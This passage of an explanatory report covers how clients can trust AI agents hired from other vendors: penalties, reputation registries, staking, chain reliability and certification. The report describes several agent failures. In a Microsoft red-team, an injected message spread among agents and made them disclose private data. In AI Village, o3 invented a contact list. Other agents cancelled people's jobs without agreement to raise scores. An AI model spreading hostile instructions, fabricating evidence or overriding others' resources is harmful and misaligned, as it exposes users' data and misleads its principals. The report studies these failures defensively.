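Passing the screening must be worth the cost for a good agent but not for a bad one. If passing costs a good agent nothing, the condition becomes c > g.

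When the cost is a penalty, it matters only as often as somebody detects the false claim. Suppose a false claim gains the vendor $10 and clients catch it 5 per cent of the time. The penalty P then has to satisfy:

0.05 × P > $10, so P > $200

If clients catch only 1 per cent of false claims, the penalty has to exceed $1,000. If they never catch any, no penalty is large enough. Money at risk can therefore reduce the amount of inspection a client needs, but it can't replace it.

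Good agents also make mistakes, which raises the penalty needed. Suppose a good summariser gets 92 per cent of contracts right and a bad one 55 per cent, the figures Mittal uses in a simulation. Suppose also that clients notice one wrong summary in twenty, and the vendor pays a penalty P each time. The bad agent's vendor then pays an average of 0.45 × 0.05 × P per contract, so P has to exceed about $444 to outweigh the $10 gain. At that penalty, the good agent's vendor pays about $1.78 per contract for honest mistakes and will probably add that to the price.

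Mittal also notes that an agent can overclaim by honestly reporting a mistaken belief about its own ability. A penalty won't deter a vendor that believes the claims on its agent's card, but it does give the vendor a reason to test the agent before publishing the card.

The paper is an analysis and reports no new measurements. Its simulation doesn't query an AI model, and it assumes that somebody can always tell whether an answer was correct. The paper supports the reasoning behind penalties but doesn't show how large they should be in a real market.

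### How reputation scores are computed

A client that has never used the summariser has to rely on reports from other clients, some of whom may be lying. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a way to weigh such reports in file-sharing networks, where users were passing round fake files. Mittal suggests a similar method for agents.

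Each participant i starts with its own record of participant j, which is the number of good results minus the number of bad ones, s_ij. It converts these records into shares of trust that add up to 1:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σₖ max(s_ik, 0)

Dividing by the total stops a dishonest participant from giving its friends unlimited scores. Participant i can then estimate its trust in a stranger, k, by weighting other participants' opinions by its trust in them:

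t_ik = Σⱼ c_ij c_jk

For example, suppose agent A gives three quarters of its trust to B and a quarter to C. If B gives 40 per cent of its own trust to D, and C gives 80 per cent, A's trust in D is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. Repeating the calculation includes the ratings of agents further along the chain, until every agent arrives at the same scores.

A group of cheats could still praise one another and nobody else. EigenTrust counters this by giving a fixed share of everyone's trust, a, to a few participants known to be honest, such as the network's founders:

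t ← (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here t is the list of scores, C is the table of trust shares and p divides the fixed share among the few trusted participants. Kamvar and colleagues call these participants essential, and warn that the method is compromised if one of them joins the cheats. In their simulations, the system greatly reduced fake downloads even when up to 70 per cent of participants colluded.

The method is less suitable for hiring agents for two reasons. Its scores are relative, so two agents with equal scores might both be excellent or both mediocre. It also depends on participants recognising bad results. Somebody who downloads a fake song finds out when they play it, but a client may never notice that an agent's summary is wrong.

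### Deposits and escrow

A vendor can also put up money in advance, called a stake, and lose some or all of it for misconduct, which is called slashing. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, modelled how large the stake should be when an agent can take its clients' money and start again under a new name. With a simple linear cost of tying up money, cheating pays more than one period of honest work unless the stake, as a share k of the value the agent handles, exceeds:

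k = (θ − f − R/v) / (1 − a)

Here v is the value the agent handles, θ is the share it could steal, f is its fee as a share of v, R is the cost of starting again, and a is the cost of tying up each dollar of stake. Suppose an agent handles $10,000, could steal 60 per cent of it, charges 5 per cent, would pay $500 to restart and loses 2 cents on each dollar staked. The stake has to be at least about $5,100, or about $5,600 if restarting is free. The formula leaves out the future business a cheat would lose and the cost of doing good work.

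Stakes this large burden honest vendors, who must tie up money worth more than half the value of the work. Gatta and colleagues point out that staking can also change how much effort an honest agent puts in.

Somebody also has to decide when the vendor loses its stake. If the client receives that stake, it has a reason to complain even about good work. A neutral judge would need evidence that clients struggle to get from remote agents, such as logs, tests or a lawyer's reading of the contract.

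Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, the client pays into escrow, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator releases the payment or refunds it. A refund is a weak deterrent because the agent's vendor loses only its fee. If a summary costs $25 and the evaluator catches 5 per cent of bad ones, the vendor's expected loss from submitting a bad summary is $1.25.

Evaluators are also too expensive for the smallest jobs. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that typical payments between agents are about one cent, while an evaluator's minimum charge can be a dollar.

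### What happened when agents got a public reputation registry

The best evidence on reputation among agents comes from ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it as a trust layer for A2A, and it went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026.

It has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description, which can link to the agent's A2A card. The reputation registry stores clients' feedback as a number with optional labels. The validation registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks, such as repeating a job or verifying a hardware attestation.

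A draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification acknowledges that fake identities can inflate an agent's reputation and that registration can't guarantee that an agent has the abilities it advertises. It leaves penalties to other systems. The draft required clients to have an agent's permission before rating it, but the live version lets anyone except the agent's owner or operator rate it.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

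| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
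| Median cost of pushing an agent's score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders, and much of the feedback seems to have come from software that rated large numbers of agents in turn. The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. Shared funding is suggestive but not conclusive, since a company might have a legitimate reason to fund many accounts.

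The flagged reviews didn't always help the agents they rated. When an agent also had other feedback, flagged reviews typically raised its score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study doesn't show whether any client lost money by relying on a false score.

The registry's built-in average is easy to distort because the number in a feedback record has no set scale or unit. Some reviewers entered a score out of 100, some a score out of 5, and some an agent's revenue in dollars. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

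Ethereum's specification relies on clients to count only reviews from reviewers they trust, and on outside services to identify those reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that such services had not yet emerged. They also found no working validation registry on the three blockchains, so the part of the design closest to inspection was missing.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records in the registries across 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026. BNB Smart Chain had 62 per cent of the identities but only 2 per cent of the feedback. These counts came from a different source than the May figures, and some are lower for the same blockchain, so the two studies can't be used to measure growth. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites separate work by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little activity behind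 them.

### Fake customers and collusive ratings

In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to gain influence. To defend against this, Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting ratings only with evidence of a payment or a task. They also suggest using the median rating instead of the average, limiting each reviewer's influence, and treating accounts funded from the same source as one reviewer.

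Proof of payment is weak by itself, because a vendor can set up a fake customer, have it pay the vendor's own agent, and lose only the transaction fee. Ramji and colleagues designed Anduin to fix this weakness. They work at Circle, which issues the digital dollars used for most of these payments and so has a commercial interest in the market.

Suppose the manufacturer already pays a translation agent. Anduin finds that agent's other customers and checks which summarisers they pay. A fake customer counts only if it has also paid the translation agent, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker's rating, measured in dollars, can't exceed what it has paid outside providers, however many fake customers it creates.

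They tested the method on records of 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a service as part of a web request. The test covered only the 813 of 136,646 buyers who, within 30 days, tried an established provider they had not used before.

| Result | Counting shared customers | Anduin's best method |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers whose next provider it ranked first | 23.2% | 22.8% |
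| Cost of taking first place for all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 |
| That cost as a share of the buyers' spending | 0.9% | 20% |
| Cost of taking first place for the largest buyer | $1.86 | $291 |

Anduin made the attack 23 times as expensive with almost no loss of accuracy, so it is the strongest defence against fake customers among these designs. But the attack still cost only $291, or 2.3 per cent of the largest buyer's spending, so a targeted attack could be profitable. The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses, and that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's agent. A real summariser that does cheap, careless work would have honest customers. Anduin would count their payments in the summariser's favour, because it predicts which provider a buyer will choose and doesn't measure the quality of the work.

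### Fresh starts and one large fraud

A vendor with a bad record can register its agent again under a new name. EigenTrust discourages this by giving newcomers no credit, but a participant with a bad record can't score below zero, so a cheat has little to lose by starting again. Under ERC-8004, identities are transferable tokens, so a vendor could instead buy one that already has good ratings.

Distrust of newcomers also hurts honest ones. Anduin can't rate a new provider until a relevant customer has paid it, and can't advise a buyer that has no payment history. A new provider can also earn trust by putting up a stake, if it has the money. An insurer could put up the stake instead, but would probably want evidence such as a certificate.

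A good reputation can itself make fraud more attractive. Gatta and colleagues show that as an agent's reputation improves, clients trust it with more valuable work, which increases both its future income and the amount it could steal. Mittal estimates the future business that a caught overclaimer loses at roughly:

p × g × δ / (1 − δ)

Here p is the chance of detection in each period, and δ is how much the vendor values a dollar next period relative to a dollar now. If p is 5 per cent, the loss exceeds g only when δ is above about 0.95. A vendor that patient would stay honest only if the gain from cheating is about the same each time. Otherwise, it could summarise small contracts honestly for a year and then steal from a client whose contract is worth a thousand times as much.

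Gatta and colleagues also found that a cheating agent may face a lighter punishment if it keeps its old name than if it takes a new one. One terrible rating barely lowers the average of a long record, whereas a new name starts with no record. A registry therefore needs a way to mark serious misconduct separately from the average rating.

The best protection against a single large fraud is to limit what a client can lose. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that a reputation score alone does not set this limit, and proposes capping a client's exposure to any group of linked identities. Alternatively, the vendor's stake can grow with the value of the work, as in Gatta and colleagues' model. The stake has to cover all the vendor's open jobs together, or the vendor could cheat ten clients at once and forfeit only one stake.

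Neither method works well for the manufacturer's main worry, a leaked contract. The fee for a summary might be $25, but a competitor might pay far more for the prices in a supply agreement, and few vendors would stake that much on a small job.

### Failures that nobody notices

The manufacturer and other clients in the same position would probably give the summariser good ratings until a bad summary caused trouble. Their ratings would reflect how convincing the summaries looked.

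Random inspection is the best reply. Suppose the manufacturer's lawyers check one summary in twenty in full, choosing it after the work arrives, and always recognise a false one. They catch 5 per cent of false summaries, so a $200 penalty is enough to deter a $10 gain. The manufacturer saves 95 per cent of the cost of checking everything. Most of the errors that do occur will still get through, because the penalty changes the vendor's behaviour but doesn't correct any summaries.

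This works only for failures that show in the summaries, so it wouldn't deter the vendor from keeping a copy of the contract.

Several of these defences depend on persistent identity, meaning that a vendor can't cheaply abandon its name.

| Defence | Does it need persistent identity? |
|---|---|
| Loss of reputation | Yes, or the vendor can escape the loss by changing its name |
| EigenTrust's trusted participants | Yes, for those participants |
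| Anduin's limit on fake customers | No, because the limit depends on money spent and not on the number of names |
| A stake paid in advance | No, because a new name doesn't recover the money |
| Random inspection | Only if the penalty is a loss of reputation or a bill sent afterwards |

A stake is therefore the main substitute for knowing who is behind an agent, but it is expensive and needs a fair judge. More simply, the manufacturer could hire agents only from registered companies that have signed a contract. A company can't shed its legal obligations by giving its agent a new name, and a court can order damages much larger than any stake. This would rule out anonymous agents and slow automatic hiring, but the delay is probably worth it for a confidential supply agreement.

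## Does checking each agent make the whole system safe?

Suppose the manufacturer hires only from registered companies, and every agent in its chain has passed its own tests. The chain can still fail more often than any single agent in it, and in ways that none of those tests would reveal.

### How reliable is a chain?

In the example, the work passes from the translator to the summariser and then to the contract-review agent. Suppose each agent is right 85 per cent of the time when it receives a correct input, and their errors are independent. Mittal gives the arithmetic for such a chain:

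0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61

The manufacturer gets a correct result about 61 per cent of the time, although no agent reports a problem. To reach 95 per cent, each of the three agents would have to be right about 98.3 per cent of the time. Longer chains are less reliable even when the agents are good, so ten agents in a row that are each right 95 per cent of the time produce a correct result only 60 per cent of the time.

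The 61 per cent figure assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches a mistake along the way. The table shows results for the same three agents under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Correct end results |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and nobody checks | 61% |
| The agents never fail on the same contract | 55% |
| The agents always fail on the same contracts | 85% |
| Each agent turns 30% of wrong inputs into a correct result | 72% |
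| A check after each step catches 30% of errors, and the agent tries again | 70% |
| A check after each step catches 80% of errors, and the agent tries again | 86% |

A chain gets more contracts right when its agents fail on the same ones. If all three agents fail only on badly scanned contracts, the rest still come out correct. But shared errors weaken the checks in the last two rows, just as they weaken a vote, because a checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent catches fewer of them.

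For those rows, the reliability of one step is:

r + (1 − r) × d × r

Here r is the agent's reliability and d is the share of errors that the check catches. The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first and that the check never rejects good work. With r at 0.85 and d at 0.8, each step is right 95.2 per cent of the time, and a sequence of three such steps is right 86 per cent of the time.

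Repair by later agents would matter most in long chains. With the 30 per cent repair rate in the table, reliability would level off at about 67 per cent as the chain grew, instead of falling towards zero. But in a study by Barrak, cited by Reid and colleagues, a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure. The manufacturer would therefore do better to pay for a check on the translation than to rely on the summariser to notice the missing "not".

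### Why safe agents can make an unsafe system

A system can also do harm even when no agent has done anything wrong by its own standards. Suppose the manufacturer sends one vendor a list of prices by product code, and another vendor a table that matches the codes to products. Neither vendor's agent can reveal what a product costs on its own, but the two agents could do so together.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can combine their capabilities to reach a forbidden one that neither can reach alone. The smallest example needs three capabilities, one of which requires both of the others. A map that records only links from one capability to another can't show the danger. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with families of agents that work like locks and keys, each with a number. Every agent is safe alone on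 every input, but a pair is unsafe when the two numbers match.

These existence proofs show that a system can be less safe than its weakest member, so a client can't establish a system's safety by finding the lowest score among its agents. The proofs don't estimate how often real pairs are dangerous. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) concludes from experiments that included Claude Code and Codex that a system's safety largely tracks its least safe member. That may be a fair rule of thumb for deception that spreads from one bad agent, but the proofs show that it doesn't always hold.

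*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three ways that groups of agents can fail. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as price fixing. The report also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely.

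| Risk factor | How it leads to failure |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another needs, or can deceive it |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection alters the behaviour of the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents that behave badly |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops |
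| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, so they miss deals that would help both |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into a group with new abilities or goals |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers gain new routes, such as using one agent to reach another |

### Errors and messages that spread

Reid and colleagues describe a false result that other agents came to accept as fact. In AI Village, a public experiment where models from several companies share a chat and file system, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event in mid-2025. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

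A test of Claude Sonnet alone would not have included o3's invention, and using models from different companies didn't prevent the failure. A record of where each file came from would have helped. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* recommends passing the original material along with an agent's output, because evidence can disappear at every handover. The contract-review agent should therefore receive the Italian annex as well as the translation and the summary.

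Hostile instructions can spread the same way. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each representing a person, posted in forums, sent messages and traded. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. In one test, the researchers sent one agent a message asking it to disclose private data and pass the request on. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 model calls that the agents' owners paid for. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

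In another test, the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against a second and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which made up further evidence. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes, so a reputation system based on such votes would have penalised the only agent that was right.

The network also helped some agents resist attacks. One agent wrote a popular post about protecting privacy, and others later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but Microsoft Research presents it as an early sign, not a tested defence.

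Microsoft contrasts GPT-5's struggles in the network with earlier marketplace experiments, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection. This suggests that resistance in one setting may not carry over to another, although the model and the attack also differed.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives similar evidence from a laboratory where twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. Its eleven case studies include unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another and uncontrolled resource use. Both studies set out to cause failures, so they show which failures are possible but not how common they are.

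Agents can delegate in a circle without any attacker, even though each could defend its own decision to ask for help. The summariser might hire a translator, which hires a legal glossary agent, which hires the summariser to explain a clause. The job never ends if each agent waits for the next, and costs keep growing if each starts new work. Branching makes this worse. If every agent hires two others, a single request produces 2,046 extra tasks over ten levels of delegation.

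### Congestion and shared budgets

*SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026), a review of attacks on groups of agents, warns that people can mistake any failure in a group for evidence that interaction between the agents caused it. A single agent might have failed in the same way, so a good experiment needs to compare the group with one agent doing the same work.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) made that comparison in 77 scenarios, with up to five models. In each scenario, several people needed the same limited resource. Either one coordinating agent acted for everybody, or each person had a separate agent. The researchers chose requests that one model could handle, so that differences would reflect coordination and not skill. The table shows results, as a share of the best possible outcome, for teams whose agents could message one another.

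| Shared resource | Model | One coordinator | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for AI model use | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| A budget for AI model use | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for adding code before a release | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| A queue for adding code before a release | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's full calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
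| A clinic's full calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |

The failures differed by model. In the budget scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Doing so usually raised the group's score, so a test that measured only that score would have rewarded it. Many agents in larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen.

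More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages (81.0 per cent) than with them (69.5 per cent), possibly because they could still read shared notes and the calendar.

Paliskara and colleagues also found remedies, which weakens any claim that teams must do worse. Stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's clinic score across all scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent. In the budget scenarios, adding a leader told to rank jobs by value lifted Claude teams of four and eight above the coordinator, but not the largest teams. Each remedy suited its own setting, and someone had to observe the whole team to know which one to apply.

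### Markets where every agent behaves sensibly

When agents hire other agents they don't know, they also affect which of those agents prosper. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this. In the larger version, 100 customers and 300 businesses each had their own agent. The customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked questions, received offers and paid. The researchers counted a purchase as satisfactory only if it included everything the customer had asked for, and they measured the customers' total benefit minus the prices they paid.

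When the search tool gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With ordinary search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' benefit by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

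The agents also favoured whichever business made the first offer. When three equally good businesses competed, the first offer won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and in many cases the third almost never won. Bansal and colleagues report that being first usually gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. If clients hired clause summarisers this way, a vendor would gain more from replying faster than from summarising more accurately. Testing a summariser's accuracy would not reveal this pressure to reply quickly, because it comes from how other companies' agents choose.

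The models are now old, the data was artificial, and neither businesses nor customers learned from experience, so the exact figures shouldn't guide anyone hiring agents today. The experiment still shows that an agent able to choose well from three options may choose badly in a crowded market.

Sellers' agents can cause a different failure by keeping prices high. An agent that sets the fee for clause summaries may learn that rivals match every price cut, and stop cutting. If rivals' agents learn the same thing, customers pay more even though the agents never sent each other a message. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets of two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing software. That software didn't use language models, but simulations have produced similar behaviour in agents that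 do. An inspector who examined one of these agents might see only sensible pricing. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion in simulated markets, cites work by Bisconti and colleagues on collective failures that arise even though each agent follows its local rules.

Agents can also cooperate in unwanted ways on things other than prices. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI describes as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve a cybersecurity test.

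### Testing the whole system

Reid and colleagues conclude that organisations have to test the assembled system over several rounds of interaction. The manufacturer could run its three agents together on mock contracts and inject faults, such as deleting a "not" from the translation, delaying the summaries or returning half a file. It could then see whether the contract-review agent catches the problem, passes it on or makes it worse.

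Running the whole chain also spares the manufacturer from guessing whether the agents' errors are independent, because each run gives one result for all three together. The rule of three still limits what the manufacturer can conclude from a few runs without errors.

A simulation may leave out the cause of a real failure, so a staged release should follow. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more as confidence grows. The chain might first handle published contracts, then expired ones, and only later a live agreement, with a lawyer reading every summary. In *Worse Together*, a team of four was a poor guide to a team of sixteen, which is a reason to expand in small steps.

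Some controls limit the damage even if nobody predicted the failure. The manufacturer could allow two levels of delegation, so that the summariser may hire a translator but the translator may not hire anyone. Microsoft Research proposes similar limits on how many times and how fast agents can pass on a message. A dishonest agent could ignore or reset the count, so this control works best against accidental loops and honest agents that carry hostile messages.

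Spending limits are harder to evade. If the manufacturer authorises €40 for the whole job, and each agent can pass on only part of what it received, the manufacturer can't lose more than €40 in fees, even if the agents hire one another in a circle. Neither spending limits nor action limits protect data. In the Microsoft Research test, all six agents had disclosed private information before the action limits stopped the message.

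For shared resources, Reid and colleagues suggest quotas and circuit breakers, which slow or pause all the agents when their total use passes a threshold. The platform has to enforce these, because a company that limits its own agents loses out to one that doesn't. Reid and colleagues add that the platform should keep the thresholds secret so that agents can't stay just below them.

The manufacturer can also write down what each agent may assume about its input and what it must guarantee about its output.

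| Agent | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | The annex is complete and legible | Every clause appears in English under its original number |
| Summariser | Every clause is in English and has a number | Every clause has a summary that quotes the line behind it |
| Contract-review agent | Every clause has a summary with a quotation | It compares every summary with company policy |

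Each agent guarantees what the next one assumes. If the annex is illegible, the translator has to stop and say so instead of guessing. A program can check most of these conditions at each handover, and if one fails, the manufacturer can see which agent is to blame. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed formats for handovers for much the same reason, citing a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from agents misunderstanding or failing to inform one another. They warn that a shared format isn't enough if two companies give a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" different meanings.

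This method covers only the properties that somebody has written down. All three agents could meet the conditions in the table even if the translation reversed the meaning of a clause. The method also can't prevent the leak of product prices unless the manufacturer adds a rule for the whole system, such as never giving the price list and the code table to outside agents that might exchange them. Only the manufacturer knows where it sent both files, so it has to apply that rule itself.

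### Fixed teams and open networks

How much of this testing is possible depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation runs, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can test all its agents together and stop them if something goes wrong. Several organisations can agree to test their agents together in a shared environment, though each may hide how its own agent works. In an open network, nobody can require every agent to take part in a test or prevent agents from changing afterwards.

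The number of combinations also grows quickly. If clients can choose among 50 summarisers, and each summariser can hire any of 50 translators, there are 2,500 possible pairs. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent takes 299 clean runs per pair, or almost 750,000 in total. Updating one summariser would make the results for 50 pairs out of date. Many pairs probably behave alike, so testers could sample them, but the proofs that safe agents can become unsafe together show that a dangerous pair needn't resemble the others.

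A list of agents can change even when it looks fixed. A company may test a service for human customers, then find that some customers have sent agents instead. Agents also adapt to one another, and an attacker can join after the test.

The manufacturer could avoid most of this for its confidential contracts by closing the network. It could approve two summarisers and three translators, forbid any other subcontractors, and require notice before an update. That leaves six chains, few enough to test each one and repeat the affected tests when an agent changes. But the manufacturer would lose the chance to find a better or cheaper agent when it needs one, which was much of the appeal of letting agents hire one another.

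## Who certifies agents, and what does a certificate cover?

The manufacturer closed its network because it could test only a few agents itself. It could consider more if someone it trusted had already examined them. A certifying body can examine an agent once for many clients. A vendor may also let an auditor see code and logs that it would never show a customer, so certification can produce evidence about an agent whose workings clients cannot inspect.

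### The parts of a certificate

| Part | What the clause summariser's certificate might contain | The risk if it is missing or vague |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The name of the standard and the release used | The client can't tell which rules the agent met |
| System covered | Clause Summariser 2.3.0, with its model, tools and data stores | The certificate may describe another of the vendor's products |
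| Evidence | Test results and an auditor's review of code and logs | The decision may rest on written policies alone |
| Issuer | The certifying body, and whoever supervises it | The vendor may have invented the certifier |
| Expiry | An end date and the date of the latest test | An old result looks current |
| Revocation | A public list of withdrawn certificates | The vendor can keep displaying a certificate it has lost |

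The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that certifies agents. Its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warns that a provider's certificates don't by themselves show that a customer has configured an agent properly. The summariser could meet its certificate's requirements and still cause a leak if the manufacturer gave it access to every file in the document store.

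The client also has to check the certifier. In older schemes, an accreditation body examines certifiers. For example, the US accreditation body ANAB approved the audit firm Schellman to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. A certifier without outside accreditation may be just as careful, but clients can judge it only by its reputation.

### AIUC-1, a standard for agents

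AIUC launched its standard, AIUC-1, in 2025 and updates it every quarter. The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | What the summariser's vendor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limits on how long it keeps contracts, and barriers between customers' data |
| Security | 10 | Defences against instructions hidden in a contract, and against actions beyond the agent's permissions |
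| Safety | 12 | Defences against harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Defences against invented clauses and misuse of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Logs, plans for handling failures, and a named person who approves changes |
| Society | 2 | Defences against use in cyberattacks or in making weapons of mass destruction |

Some requirements are optional, so two certified agents may have met different requirements. Each requirement also has a list of controls, marked "should" or "may". Under the one on tool calls, for instance, a vendor "should" restrict the agent to approved functions and limit its transactions, and "may" make the agent ask a person before a sensitive action.

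A few of the controls deal with agents that work together. Vendors should authenticate whoever calls their agent, for example by requiring both agents to prove their identity. They may also publish agent cards that declare each agent's abilities, tools and permissions, and may prevent an agent from silently inheriting another agent's greater permissions. The requirement to vet suppliers names the companies that provide AI models, so an auditor who followed its wording might never look at the translator that the summariser hires.

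The data and privacy domain could help with the manufacturer's main worry, that the vendor might keep a copy of the contract. The vendor must tell customers how long it keeps their data, and should enforce that limit with technical controls such as automatic deletion. Auditors review production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits agents against the standard. They could therefore see whether the vendor had switched deletion on, which the manufacturer can't see.

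### How an agent gets certified

Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes an assessment that usually takes four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard. For the clause summariser, the process would run as follows:

1. The vendor defines which agent the certificate will cover.
2. AIUC compares the vendor's policies and safeguards with the standard, then helps the vendor fix any gaps.
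3. AIUC attacks the agent with test scenarios, looking for problems such as leaked data, invented answers and unsafe tool calls.
4. An outside auditor examines the evidence and writes a report.
5. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, but only if the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a certified company that makes customer-service agents. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells software for testing AI, reports more than 5,000 test scenarios. It says this number reflects coverage of attack categories, not 5,000 separate techniques. For instance, one hidden instruction might appear in several languages, or reach the agent through a tool instead of a user.

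KPMG (2026) reports that its agent platform, aIQ Capture, underwent more than 900 tests before AIUC certified it in August 2026. The announcement doesn't give the number of failures. Even if the platform passed every test, it could still fail in rare cases. The results also might not predict how it handles deliberate attacks, which aren't a random sample of contracts.

The legal department most wants to know how accurately the agent does its main job, but none of the standard's 51 requirements sets a minimum accuracy for that. The tests for invented output could catch a summariser that makes up a clause, but one that drops an exception might pass. A vendor could narrow this gap by listing missed exceptions among its agent's high-risk outputs, because the standard requires quarterly outside tests of additional risks the vendor has defined. The manufacturer would have to read the report to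 find out whether the vendor had done so.

According to Mindgard, the voice-agent company ElevenLabs was the first to earn a certificate. KPMG also lists Fin, the coding tools Cursor and Lovable, and Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, as certified, so at least one certificate covers work similar to the contract example. Fieldguide (2026), whose agents help accountants with audits, announced in May that it had earned one too. These announcements show that companies want the certificate, but they include no figures on whether certified agents fail less often than uncertified ones.

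In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, backed the scheme. The partners describe their joint offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). In a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a service company's general controls, such as those for security and confidentiality. For the clause summariser, SOC 2 would cover the vendor's wider operations, and AIUC-1 would cover the agent.

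### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers this the most serious question about the scheme and cites security researcher Zack Korman's argument that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC's business grows when more vendors pass, so it has a reason not to fail many of them.

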